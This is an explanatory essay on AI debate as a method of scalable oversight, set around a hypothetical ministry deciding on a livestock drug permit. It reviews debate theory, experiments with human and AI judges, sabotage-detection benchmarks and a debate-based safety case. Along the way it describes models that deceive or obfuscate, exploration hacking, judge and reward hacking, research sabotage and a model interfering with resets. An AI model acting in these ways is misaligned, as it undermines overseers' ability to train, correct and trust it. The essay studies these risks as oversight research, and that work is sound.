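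The July 2026 version of the work corrects the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability incorrectly. The three researchers who found and fixed the error later helped design a simpler set of rules.

### A rule against fragile arguments

Under Li and colleagues' rules, the defender breaks its claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the opponent then shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent selects a sub-claim at random, with probabilities set by the rules, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. A person judges the sub-claim at the end.

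Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 90 published papers are correct and support it, and the defender says that 60 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 45 really do, so the defender has lied about at least 15 of the 60. A paper picked at random from the 60 exposes a lie with a probability of at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 15/60 = 1/4

The chance that ten such picks would all miss the bad papers is only about 6 percent. The opponent doesn't have to know which papers are bad, whereas in the 2018 theorem it had to know where the lie was.

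Now suppose the defender says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single bad paper among the 50 would overturn the majority, so the opponent would have to check them all. Under the new rules, the opponent can win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to a single error. Li and colleagues consider this natural where human judgements are imprecise, because a conclusion that requires every judgement to be right is suspect.

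They measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A block is any set of sub-claims whose answers, if all of them were wrong, would reverse the conclusion. The opponent gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where the weights in every block sum to at least 1

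If 60 of 90 papers support the conclusion, it takes 15 errors to reverse the majority, so a weight of 1/15 for each of the 60 is enough, and the total weight ρ is 60/15, or 4. If 50 of 99 support it, one error is enough to reverse the majority, so a single paper is a block, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and ρ is 50. If the opponent picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

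A sub-claim may rest on further sub-claims. With d levels, the chance of following a lie all the way down is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the opponent needs about ρᵈ debates to have a good chance of exposing it. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and about 190 debates have a 95 percent chance. If each claim rests on 90 sub-claims, checking everything would mean judging 90 × 90 × 90, or 729,000, claims.

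These guarantees apply to each question separately, so they are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, although both methods cover the same class of problems. An honest defender with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and an honest opponent catches a lie with at least the stated probability, whatever the defender does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides, so neither has to guess the other's strategy. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be easier to reach in training.

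They also prove that no other rules can do much better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can ask what a person would say but can't inspect how the person decides. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgements. With ρ = 4, d = 3 levels and 95 percent reliability, the minimum is 58 judgements. The bound holds even if the checker sees the entire argument in advance, as long as each final judgement concerns a different question.

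In other areas of computer science, researchers have got around such limits by using the judging program's code. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, since nobody can read its code. They also discuss a method that Chen, Kalai and Xi proposed in July 2026, in which one AI system proves its answer without an opponent. It works if the calculation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. Public policy arguments may often lack both properties.

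### A thousand pathways to disaster

Li and colleagues do not apply their result to public policy, so this example goes beyond their claims. Suppose the defender lists 1,000 ways the livestock permit could lead to disaster, through different drugs, bacteria, foods and hospitals, and claims that none of them will happen. The conclusion is false if any of these 1,000 sub-claims is false, so each sub-claim is a block on its own and ρ is 1,000.

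If exactly one pathway is dangerous, checking one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Checking 100 different pathways raises the chance to 10 percent, and a 95 percent chance requires checking 950. If the ministry refuses to hear arguments with a sensitivity above 10, the defender loses immediately, even if all 1,000 pathways are safe, because the rule depends only on the argument's structure.

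A ministry that relied on this rule would treat safe and harmful permits alike whenever their defenders had no better argument. As with a general long-run objection, the rule would not reduce the share of harmful policies among those the ministry approved. Refusing a permit could fail the same test, and officials could then endorse neither option, as under the strict precautionary principle.

Rearranging the list doesn't help. The defender could divide the pathways into ten groups, each group into ten smaller ones, and each of those into ten single pathways. Every step would then have a sensitivity of 10 and pass the test, but three levels would still require about 1,000 (10³) debates.

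Whether that is too many depends on the decision. If an official could judge a pathway in ten minutes, 1,000 would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. A ministry might well spend that time on a national policy, but it could not check every pathway if each needed its own laboratory study or if there were a million of them. Somebody would also have to show that the list was complete, and an argument that nobody has forgotten a pathway is likely to be fragile too.

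### An opponent that knows where to look

Random checks are necessary only when the opponent doesn't know which sub-claim is false. An opponent that knows about the chemical relative can challenge that pathway directly, so the officials need to judge only one claim. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which assumes a checker that learns about human judgements only by asking for them. Li and colleagues leave open whether debate rules could make better use of an opponent that can solve the same problems as the defender.

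Suppose the opponent recognises the dangerous pathway 80 percent of the time, and when it doesn't, the officials check 100 of the 1,000 at random. Together they find the danger in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82 percent, of cases, so almost all of the protection comes from the opponent's knowledge. With a more robust argument, where ρ is 4, ten random checks would raise detection from 80 to about 99 percent.

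*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) supports the same point. It studies debate query complexity, the number of queries needed to judge a debate. A proof that some problem in P requires log(n) + 6 queries for a question of length n, or about 26 for a question a million bits long, would also yield new results about the minimum size of circuits, where progress is notoriously hard. Nobody is therefore likely to prove soon that judges of such problems need many more queries than that. The officials' time may be a smaller obstacle than it seems, if the opponent can find the right thing to show them.

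A dishonest defender can try to make the opponent's knowledge useless by dividing the claim differently. It might say that no outbreak will begin in any of the country's 40 districts in any of the next 25 years, which again makes 1,000 sub-claims. The opponent knows that the drugs are related and that an outbreak is likely somewhere, but it can't work out from the chemistry where or when.

The opponent could answer with its own argument, and each side would then say that the other's must contain a mistake, as in the example about prime numbers. If the opponent's argument rests on two facts that the laboratory can confirm, the officials can check all of it and ignore the 1,000 sub-claims. The microbiologist who has only her experience has no such argument, so the obfuscation would work against her. The ministry could also let the opponent choose how to divide the claim. If the permit lists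 12 drugs and the opponent asks for one sub-claim about each, it has to search 12 sub-claims instead of 1,000.

### Finding a more stable claim

The defender needs only one stable argument, so it can look for another way to support the permit. Some restatements are much easier to check, but several of them no longer show that the permit is safe.

| What the defender claims | Errors that would overturn it | ρ | Difficulty |
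|---|---|---|---|
| None of 1,000 pathways leads to disaster | 1 | 1,000 | Too fragile, even if true |
| At least 900 of the pathways are safe, since 990 are | 91 | About 11 | Leaves room for 100 disasters |
| Most of 90 studies find no harm, since 60 do | 15 | 4 | All the studies may miss the same harm |
| At least one of three safeguards will work, since all three will | 3 | 1 | Each must be enough to stop every disaster |

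The claims about 900 pathways and 90 studies are stable because they can hold despite some exceptions. Such claims are suitable for assessing harm that builds up from many small losses, such as slightly slower recoveries in many districts. If the permit reduces yields on a few farms, the officials can still approve it. But this reasoning doesn't work for a disaster that would be unacceptable even once.

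The claim about safeguards is different because it is false only if every safeguard fails. Suppose the permit bans every drug related to a hospital drug, farms must sterilise all waste and meat before it leaves, and hospitals keep a reserve drug that no farm may use. If any one of these would be enough to prevent a disaster, the defender's conclusion is false only when all three fail. In that case, the opponent can challenge any of the three and be certain to find a false claim. Engineers use overlapping safeguards for a similar reason, so that a single mistake can't cause an accident.

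The defender still has to argue for each safeguard. To show that the ban covers every related drug, the defender must make a sub-claim about each of the 12 drugs on the list, and a single error would defeat the whole argument. That step has a sensitivity of 12, far below 1,000. The ministry achieves this lower sensitivity by changing the permit so that its safety depends on fewer facts, which rewording the original permit could not do. The drawback is that farmers lose some of the drugs and have to sterilise their waste.

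In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest separating precise claims from imprecise ones. Software could verify mathematical sub-claims, which are often fragile, and debate could handle sub-claims that rest on uncertain evidence. In the livestock case, a computer could recalculate every month of a forecast without input from the officials. But it couldn't check whether the forecast's assumptions about bacteria were right, so a fragile argument about those assumptions would remain fragile.

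### Debaters have to learn what persuades the judge

These guarantees all apply to debaters that already know how the judge will respond. In training, debaters have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study that process in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* and find that rules that work well for playing a debate may not be suitable for learning from it.

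In one of their examples, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question repeatedly. The defender can use one of two arguments, but neither debater knows which is informative. If the defender uses the informative one, the judge always gives the true answer; otherwise, the judge adopts the opponent's answer. The defender has a one-in-four chance of starting with both the wrong answer and the uninformative argument. If the opponent then agrees, the defender wins, sees no reason to change, and keeps giving the wrong answer forever.

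Even if an opponent wants to win, it has no reason to disagree if it cares only about its worst possible result, because against a strong enough defender it would lose every round whatever it said. Lechner and colleagues suggest scoring debaters by regret, which penalizes an opponent for losing only if some reply could have won. With that change, the expected number of mistakes in the example is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

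In another example, opposed debaters that minimise regret can still be wrong about half of all questions, while debaters that work together are wrong at most once. Lechner and colleagues therefore recommend more research on cooperative training. However, their cooperating debaters share the aim of learning the truth, and a ministry worried about a deceptive defender can't assume that the defender has this aim.

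Lechner and colleagues also examine what happens when the judge sometimes gives the wrong verdict. In ordinary online learning, a system predicts an answer and then sees the correct one. If k of those answers are wrong and k is large, the system makes not many more than k mistakes. In debate, the system sees only who won. They prove that k wrong verdicts can then cause mistakes in proportion to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. If d is 20, then 100 wrong verdicts could cause roughly 2,000 mistakes, depending on a constant factor. For cooperating debaters, they give a learning method that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average.

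These are worst cases built from artificial problems, and training on real questions may go better. But the livestock ministry has a particular reason to worry about them. If its officials wrongly dismiss a warning about resistance, the debaters learn that such warnings lose debates. The hospitals may not see the consequences for thirty years, and until then no later verdict is likely to correct what the debaters learned.

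## Whether AI opponents find the flaw and judges believe them

How much harm wrong verdicts do in training depends on how often judges give them. Researchers have been measuring this since 2022, first with people as judges and later with AI systems too. They need questions with known answers, to check the judge's verdicts, and a judge who would often be wrong without help. Their results disagree, and much of the disagreement seems to come from the different ways they made the judge weak.

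### Hiding a text from the judge

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard questions about long texts. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that single-turn debate did not help people answer the questions (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*), and they found the same for two-turn debate. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the text to the debaters but hid it from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer and the judge asks questions. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judges, and had strong language models debate in front of weaker models and people. Debate helped both kinds of judge, and it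 helped more when the debaters were optimised for persuasiveness.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) then tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic tasks, with no information hidden from the judge. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone. According to Carro and colleagues, it could even reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. In *Training language models to win debates with self-play improves judge accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models by having them debate themselves, and judges became more accurate.

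Debate has an advantage when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot. Suppose the question is whether a character in a story had the key. The honest debater quotes the sentence in which she picks it up, and the other debater has no sentence that shows the opposite. The judge learns the answer without difficult reasoning. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the gains in these experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, add that hiding information is a poor substitute for a real difference in ability, because a clever enough lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject.

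In some policy debates, an opponent can quote evidence that the judges have not seen. The livestock officials have not read the chemistry literature, so an opponent can show them a study of the two related drugs. But no existing document records what hospitals will prescribe in thirty years. On that question, the officials and the debaters can all read the same studies, and the difficulty is deciding what the studies imply.

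### People who each judged one debate

Carro and colleagues chose judges who lacked specialist knowledge, and did not hide any text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten in each of ten fields such as nuclear fusion, quantum computing and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one was that it had never sustained a fusion reaction. Participants chose the statement that seemed right, read a debate in which two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and then chose again. The 507 participants were divided among five experiments, so only some of them contributed to the main debate result.

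| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate on the same question and from voting were statistically significant, but the gain on a different question was not. That last result only weakly suggests that people learned something general about the topic.

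The main result is encouraging, but less so than it first appears. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. If everyone had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for their second answer, the average score would have risen from 41 to 50 percent, about half of the observed gain. Coin tossers would also get 53 or more right about one time in eleven. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate moved people towards the truth than that it made their judgments reliable. Another group, which read debates before discussing them, rose from 52.0 to 63.0 percent. This gain was not significant after correction for the number of tests, but because the group started close to 50 percent, it makes an unlucky start a less likely explanation for the whole effect.

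In these debates, one side always defended the true statement, so nobody had to discover it. The experiment measures whether judges believe a true case once they hear it. The result, 57.6 percent, is well below the 85 percent used in the earlier calculation of the share of harmful recommendations the ministry rejects. Replacing 85 percent with 57.6 percent, and keeping the other invented figures, lowers that share from 52 to 35 percent. The livestock officials could do better, because they can telephone a laboratory, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants could rely only on what the debaters told them. The officials could also do worse on a question with several steps. Carro and colleagues describe their questions as structurally simple, and say that no specialists checked the statements.

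Participants were more accurate when they were highly confident. Those who had read a debate on the question they were answering judged correctly 61.3 percent of the time. When they put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, as they did in 28 percent of judgements, they were correct 75 percent of the time. A ministry could treat an unsure verdict as no verdict and order more research, but it would also need to be careful with confident verdicts, since a quarter of them were wrong here.

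Groups gained more from voting than from discussion. Participants who discussed a debate scored 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it. These figures are weak evidence about officials who share a prejudice, because voting does not correct it.

### The same debates in front of AI judges

Training a model by debate can require far more verdicts than people have time to give, so developers would like to use AI judges. Carro and colleagues showed the debates to several models, chosen because they scored lower than the debater on standard tests.

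| AI judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, were statistically significant. Most of these judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could add little, and the false side could persuade them to abandon a correct answer. Gemma's final accuracy was no better than chance, so a developer who trained debaters against such a judge would reward false arguments about half the time.

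The researchers also gave some judges a false belief in their instructions, such as that nobody has achieved controlled fusion on Earth. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4 to 20 percent. These figures may partly reflect obedience, since the instructions told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view, though also to revise it if they heard strong reasons. A ministry should still be careful what it tells an AI judge, because the opponent may not be able to correct a false claim in the instructions, such as "veterinary drugs pose no risk to patients".

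### Objections that a judge can check

Elasky and colleagues got a better result with AI judges, although their judges also saw the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out a rule from coloured grids. A weaker model judged each solution after seeing arguments from either the proposer and a critic or, for comparison, the proposer alone.

They scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70 percent of the time without ever catching an error. For one kind of answer, such as "incorrect", the F1 score is

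F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "correct" and "incorrect". The judge that approves everything scores 0.82 on "correct" and 0 on "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

| Problems | Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
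| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |

The gain for the first Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, judges endorsed incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and hardly ever rejected more of the correct ones.

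The first two programming pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability, but only one of them benefited from debate, so a large gap does not explain the pattern. As the first section described, Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors and whether the judge checks what the critic says. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, also describes a threshold, with debate helping when the judge was capable enough. Five pairs are too few to separate these explanations. The difference matters to a ministry because the first explanation would favour looking for a better critic and the second a better judge.

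AI judges benefited here but not, in general, in Carro and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the judges here could check the objections themselves. If a critic says that a program gives the wrong output for a certain input, the judge can work through the program to see whether that is true. A judge who reads that the Joint European Torus produced 59 megajoules has no similar way to check the figure. Both kinds of objection could come up in the livestock debate, one about the chemical relative and another about what farmers will do in 2050.

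The roles differ too. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a solution it thought was right, so disagreement was itself a sign of error. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side had to defend the false statement, so the judge could learn nothing from the disagreement itself. The two studies also use different baselines. Carro and colleagues tested whether a judge improved on its own first answer, while the table above compares judges who heard a critic with judges who heard only the proposer, which tends to make a judge more inclined to agree.

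Elasky and colleagues found that a critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit, and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference. That would allow shorter debates, but the finding may not carry over to policy. A program that fails on a valid input is wrong whatever the proposer says afterwards, whereas the outcome of the livestock debate depended on the opponent's answer to the defender's reply.

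### Finding a flaw that someone has hidden

Judges can act only on flaws that an opponent finds. Saunders and colleagues (2022), cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. Greater ability therefore helps both sides, and it isn't obvious which side gains more. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. For a given gap in strength, debate had the highest success rate, but success rates in all four games fell as the stronger system improved.

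*Research Sabotage in ML Codebases* (2026) introduced the hardest test so far, Auditing Sabotage Bench, which consists of nine machine-learning research projects and altered versions that contain a deliberate flaw. Auditors estimate how likely it is that a project is sabotaged. The best AI auditor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, achieved an AUROC of 0.77, and the fix it ranked first was right 42 percent of the time. People assisted by AI did slightly worse.

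AUROC measures how well an auditor ranks projects by suspicion. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged project scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if an auditor gives three sabotaged projects scores of 90, 60 and 40, and three honest ones scores of 70, 30 and 20, the sabotaged project scores higher in seven of the nine possible sabotaged-honest pairs. The AUROC is therefore 7/9, or about 0.78.

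An auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 would catch only about 41 percent of sabotaged projects if it falsely flagged one honest project in ten. This estimate assumes that the scores of honest and sabotaged projects follow bell curves of equal width.

In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark to test whether debate helps an AI judge, and found little or no benefit over a judge working alone. They had more success with many agents working in parallel, each checking for one specific kind of sabotage. This raised the AUROC by about 0.09, but the difference could be due to chance. If the gain is real, it would be worth having, because under the same assumptions as before, an increase from 0.77 to 0.86 would raise the share of sabotaged projects caught from 41 to about 60 percent.

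The work is unfinished and the benchmark has only nine original projects, so neither result is firm. But the lack of benefit from debate fits what Elasky and colleagues found, because a critic that recognises errors no better than the judge gives the judge little help. Research sabotage is also closer to the ministry's problem than a programming puzzle is, because the flaw is subtle, the material is long, and nobody tells the opponent where to look.

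Dividing the search among several agents suits the long list of pathways to disaster described in the previous section. The ministry could give each agent a separate task, such as comparing each drug on the permit with every hospital drug or checking how bacteria travel from farms, and then hold a debate only on what the agents report. This makes it more likely that an agent examines the right pathway, as long as that pathway is on the list.

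### Whether the true side is more persuasive

All of these experiments used questions with agreed answers, which is rare for the questions that divide the public. *AI debate aids assessment of controversial claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) came closer to those questions by testing factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Like Carro and colleagues, it compared judges who began with mainstream beliefs and judges who began as sceptics. Carro and colleagues report that people gained less from debate in the Rahman study than in their own, although people in the Rahman study also started from a higher level. In the Rahman study, AI judges given a human persona did better than both people and AI judges without one. Carro and colleagues gave their AI judges beliefs but could not reproduce that advantage, and those judges ended close to human accuracy.

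Whether the climate is warming is a question with a factual answer, unlike "Should the ministry approve the permit?" Carro and colleagues point out that the subjects on which people have the strongest opinions often lack an objective answer, so researchers can see whether a debate changed someone's mind but not whether it improved their judgement. The economist Robin Hanson's July 2026 proposal to have language models judge policy debates would face the same difficulty, because testing it would require some way to tell which verdicts were right.

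Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI systems can persuade people better than human experts can. In a debate, however, an AI system argues on each side, and greater skill helps both. Suppose debaters are rated on the Elo scale used in chess, and each is 100 points stronger when defending the truth than when defending a falsehood. The true side then wins 64 percent of the time. If both sides gain 300 points, it still wins 64 percent of the time, because Elo win rates depend only on the difference between the ratings. More persuasive debaters therefore improve debate only if the true side gains more than the false side.

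Khan and colleagues found such a gain when the debaters could quote a hidden text. Some evidence from debates without such a text points the other way. Carro and colleagues had panels of three AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. When the judges were copies of the same model, outnumbered judges who had been given the true belief changed sides in 26 percent of cases. Outnumbered judges given the false belief were less confident, but changed sides in only 18 percent. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with 19 percent changing from the true belief and 26 percent from the false one. The reversal could be due to chance in panels of three, but it was clear in panels of seven. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive among similar judges, or that models hold more firmly to a false belief they have been told to hold. They recorded these changes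 during the judges' discussion, so the figures don't show directly that lying debaters have an advantage.

A 2025 study by members of the same team used questions without a single right answer and found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This favors the correct side when the model's belief is correct. But if the model wrongly believes that farm drugs are harmless to people, the copy defending the permit will argue more persuasively than the copy opposing it.

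Training can change how debaters persuade as well as how persuasive they are. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI judge. The proposed answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior known as judge hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a better outcome. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that debate training produces less reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing the task as intended) than ordinary training on AI feedback. That is an improvement for a developer who would otherwise use ordinary training, but it doesn't show that a judge's weak points will be harder to exploit on questions whose answers nobody can check.

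### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang and colleagues propose replacing competitive debate with disagreement resolution, in which two AI consultants start with different answers but share the goal of finding the right one.

1. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which they really differ.
2. Each reconsiders how likely the two answers are to be correct.
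3. Each keeps its own answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or run out of turns, and the judge then decides.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three collections of expert-level questions, with judges weaker than the consultants. The judges were right 62.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 49.2 percent after an ordinary debate. In one condition, the difference was 27.5 percentage points.

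Most of the benefit comes from questions that the judge no longer has to settle. Let P be the probability that the consultants agree on the right answer, D the probability that they still disagree at the end, and q the judge's chance of choosing correctly in that case. If the judge almost always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is roughly

P + q × D

In an ordinary debate, the debaters cannot concede, so P is 0, D is 1, and accuracy is q. Suppose q is 55 percent. If the consultants agree on the right answer in 60 percent of cases, agree on the wrong one in 15 percent, and remain divided in 25 percent, accuracy rises from debate's 55 percent to about 74 percent. But if they agree on the right answer in only 35 percent of cases and on the wrong one in 50 percent, accuracy falls to about 43 percent.

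Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap. Their case for their method assumes that the consultants follow instructions, reason reliably, and judge their own certainty reasonably well. They acknowledge that a dishonest model would be a problem for the method, and they consider debate similarly vulnerable.

Their analysis starts from questions on which the consultants disagree and one is right. This leaves out the ministry's most worrying case, in which both systems overlook the chemical relative. A debater that has to oppose the permit will leave some objection on the record, even a poor one, and an official may notice that the defender never answered it. If two consultants talk each other out of a true objection, the officials will receive an agreed recommendation without it. Letting the consultants persuade each other is more attractive for honest mistakes,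 where one system knows something that the other would accept at once. If the ministry suspects that the defender is hiding a danger, it has more reason to keep an opponent that isn't allowed to give in.

### Questions about the distant future

None of the experiments described here tested debate on a policy whose harm appeared decades later. The correct answers came from a story, a published fact, a test program or a flaw the researchers had planted, and the judge could have checked most of them in minutes with the right source.

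A natural test would give the debaters an old decision whose results are now known, with only the evidence that officials had at the time, and check whether the opponent identifies the harm that followed. But language models' training data already includes those results, so a warning against putting lead in petrol would show only that the opponent had learned of the harm in training. Carro and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. On questions they had chosen to be unfamiliar, AI judges without any assigned belief answered correctly about 80 percent of the time before they read any of the debate.

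Researchers could avoid this by simulating a country, computing each policy's effects after thirty years, and showing the debaters only the early data. They would then know the right answer and could vary how long the harm takes to appear while keeping everything else the same. But the results would depend on the causes they built into the simulation, and an opponent that succeeded there might still miss a kind of danger that nobody had thought to include.

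The training studies are experiments, and their success is not evidence that a laboratory relies on debate to supervise the models it releases. Buhl and colleagues present debate as part of a research agenda at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and their argument for debate's safety still depends on good human judgements and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

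## What a debate verdict is worth when the decision is made once

Buhl and colleagues give the most developed account of what debate training might guarantee. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Many of the details are hypothetical, and much of the evidence would have to come from future research. If the argument succeeded, it would establish a limit on how often a model gives bad answers. The livestock ministry has only one permit to sign, so it also has to ask what that limit means for a single answer.

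### The safety case, claim by claim

In the sketch, an AI company uses a model for AI research. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements and assumes the model is not extremely superhuman.

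The argument makes four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. While the company uses the model, the share of wrong answers stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, a model with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The main threat to the claim about training is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward this way. One idea is to freeze the defender and keep training the opponent. If the defender's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. They don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee and call this a major gap.

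The claim about wrong answers treats debate as a shortcut for the larger process that Irving describes, in which simulated human judges would follow every branch of the argument, so it fails if those judges make systematic mistakes. It can also fail because the sketch uses the prover-estimator rules, which leave out cross-examination. A debater could use "safe" to mean safe for the animals in one sub-claim and safe for patients in another, and a judge who saw only one sub-claim might not notice.

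The company debates every answer the model gives and regularly retrains the model to keep the error rate from drifting. This guards against a model that behaves well in training but differently afterwards. Because the verdicts come from the debates, a ministry could keep retraining without waiting thirty years to observe results, but it would also keep repeating its officials' mistakes.

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, and their argument depends on sabotage requiring several bad actions. If the model takes 100 actions before a reset and each has a 1 percent chance of being bad, the chance of five or more bad actions is about 0.3 percent. If sabotage took only one bad action instead of five, the chance would be 63 percent. These calculations treat bad actions as independent, and a model that coordinated its errors would be much more likely to succeed.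 The resets are meant to prevent such coordination, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the model might interfere with them.

The paper concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Even a completed argument would cover only a setting chosen because it tolerates some errors.

### From many decisions to one

Let r be the most that any single decision can cost, k the delay before retraining, measured in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system is at most proportional to

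r × k × √T

The bound on the average loss per decision is therefore proportional to r × k / √T, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. If k is 10 and T is 10,000, the bound is 0.1 × r, ignoring the constant factor. If T is 1, it is 10 × r, which is more than the largest possible loss from the decision, so the bound is uninformative. An imperfect training objective adds about r × ε′ per decision, however many decisions there are.

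Suppose the error limit is 1 percent. A ministry that acts on 1,000 small recommendations, such as how often to inspect each farm, can expect about 10 bad ones, which it can reverse and examine for a common cause. If it instead acts on one irreversible recommendation, it has a 1 percent chance of losing everything at stake.

If the irreversible mistake does 1,000 times as much damage as a small one, the expected loss is the same in both cases, equal to 10 small mistakes. But only the small mistakes can be corrected. If the ministry reverses each one after a tenth of the damage is done, its expected loss falls to one small mistake, while the expected loss from the irreversible decision stays at 10. Buhl and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings their last claim fails by definition, and that the claim about a steady error rate also fails because retraining can no longer correct errors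 in time.

Even the 1 percent figure applies to the permit only if the permit is a typical question. An error rate can average 1 percent over many questions and still be very high on a few of them.

| Type of question | Number | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 990 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Unusual | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |

If a type of question makes up a share w of the total, an overall limit of ε on the error rate guarantees only that the error rate for that type is at most ε / w. Here the unusual questions make up 1 percent of the total and the overall limit is also 1 percent, so their error rate could be as high as 100 percent. To guarantee that it is at most 10 percent, the developer would need an overall limit of 0.1 percent.

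The livestock permit is likely to be one of the unusual questions, because its worst effects arrive late and it includes a kind of value judgement that the safety case leaves out. The ministry could make the value judgement itself and use debate only for the factual parts, but the forecasts would still be unlike the research tasks in the sketch. Buhl and colleagues suggest that people may make fewer errors when the errors would be severe. That seems plausible for a bridge that might collapse tomorrow, but less so for a harm that no one in office will live to be held accountable for. Li and colleagues' rules do give guarantees for individual questions, but these help only a defender who has a stable argument, and only if the judge gets the final sub-claim right.

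Buhl and colleagues propose stricter checking for important outputs. In the sketch, the company accepts a research paper only if it passes all n debates. This would catch more of the objections that the opponent misses by chance, but none of those it always misses. It would also block some good policies. If the ministry required ten debates, a harmless permit with a 95 percent chance of passing each one would have only a 60 percent chance of passing all ten.

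### Adjourning and reviewing
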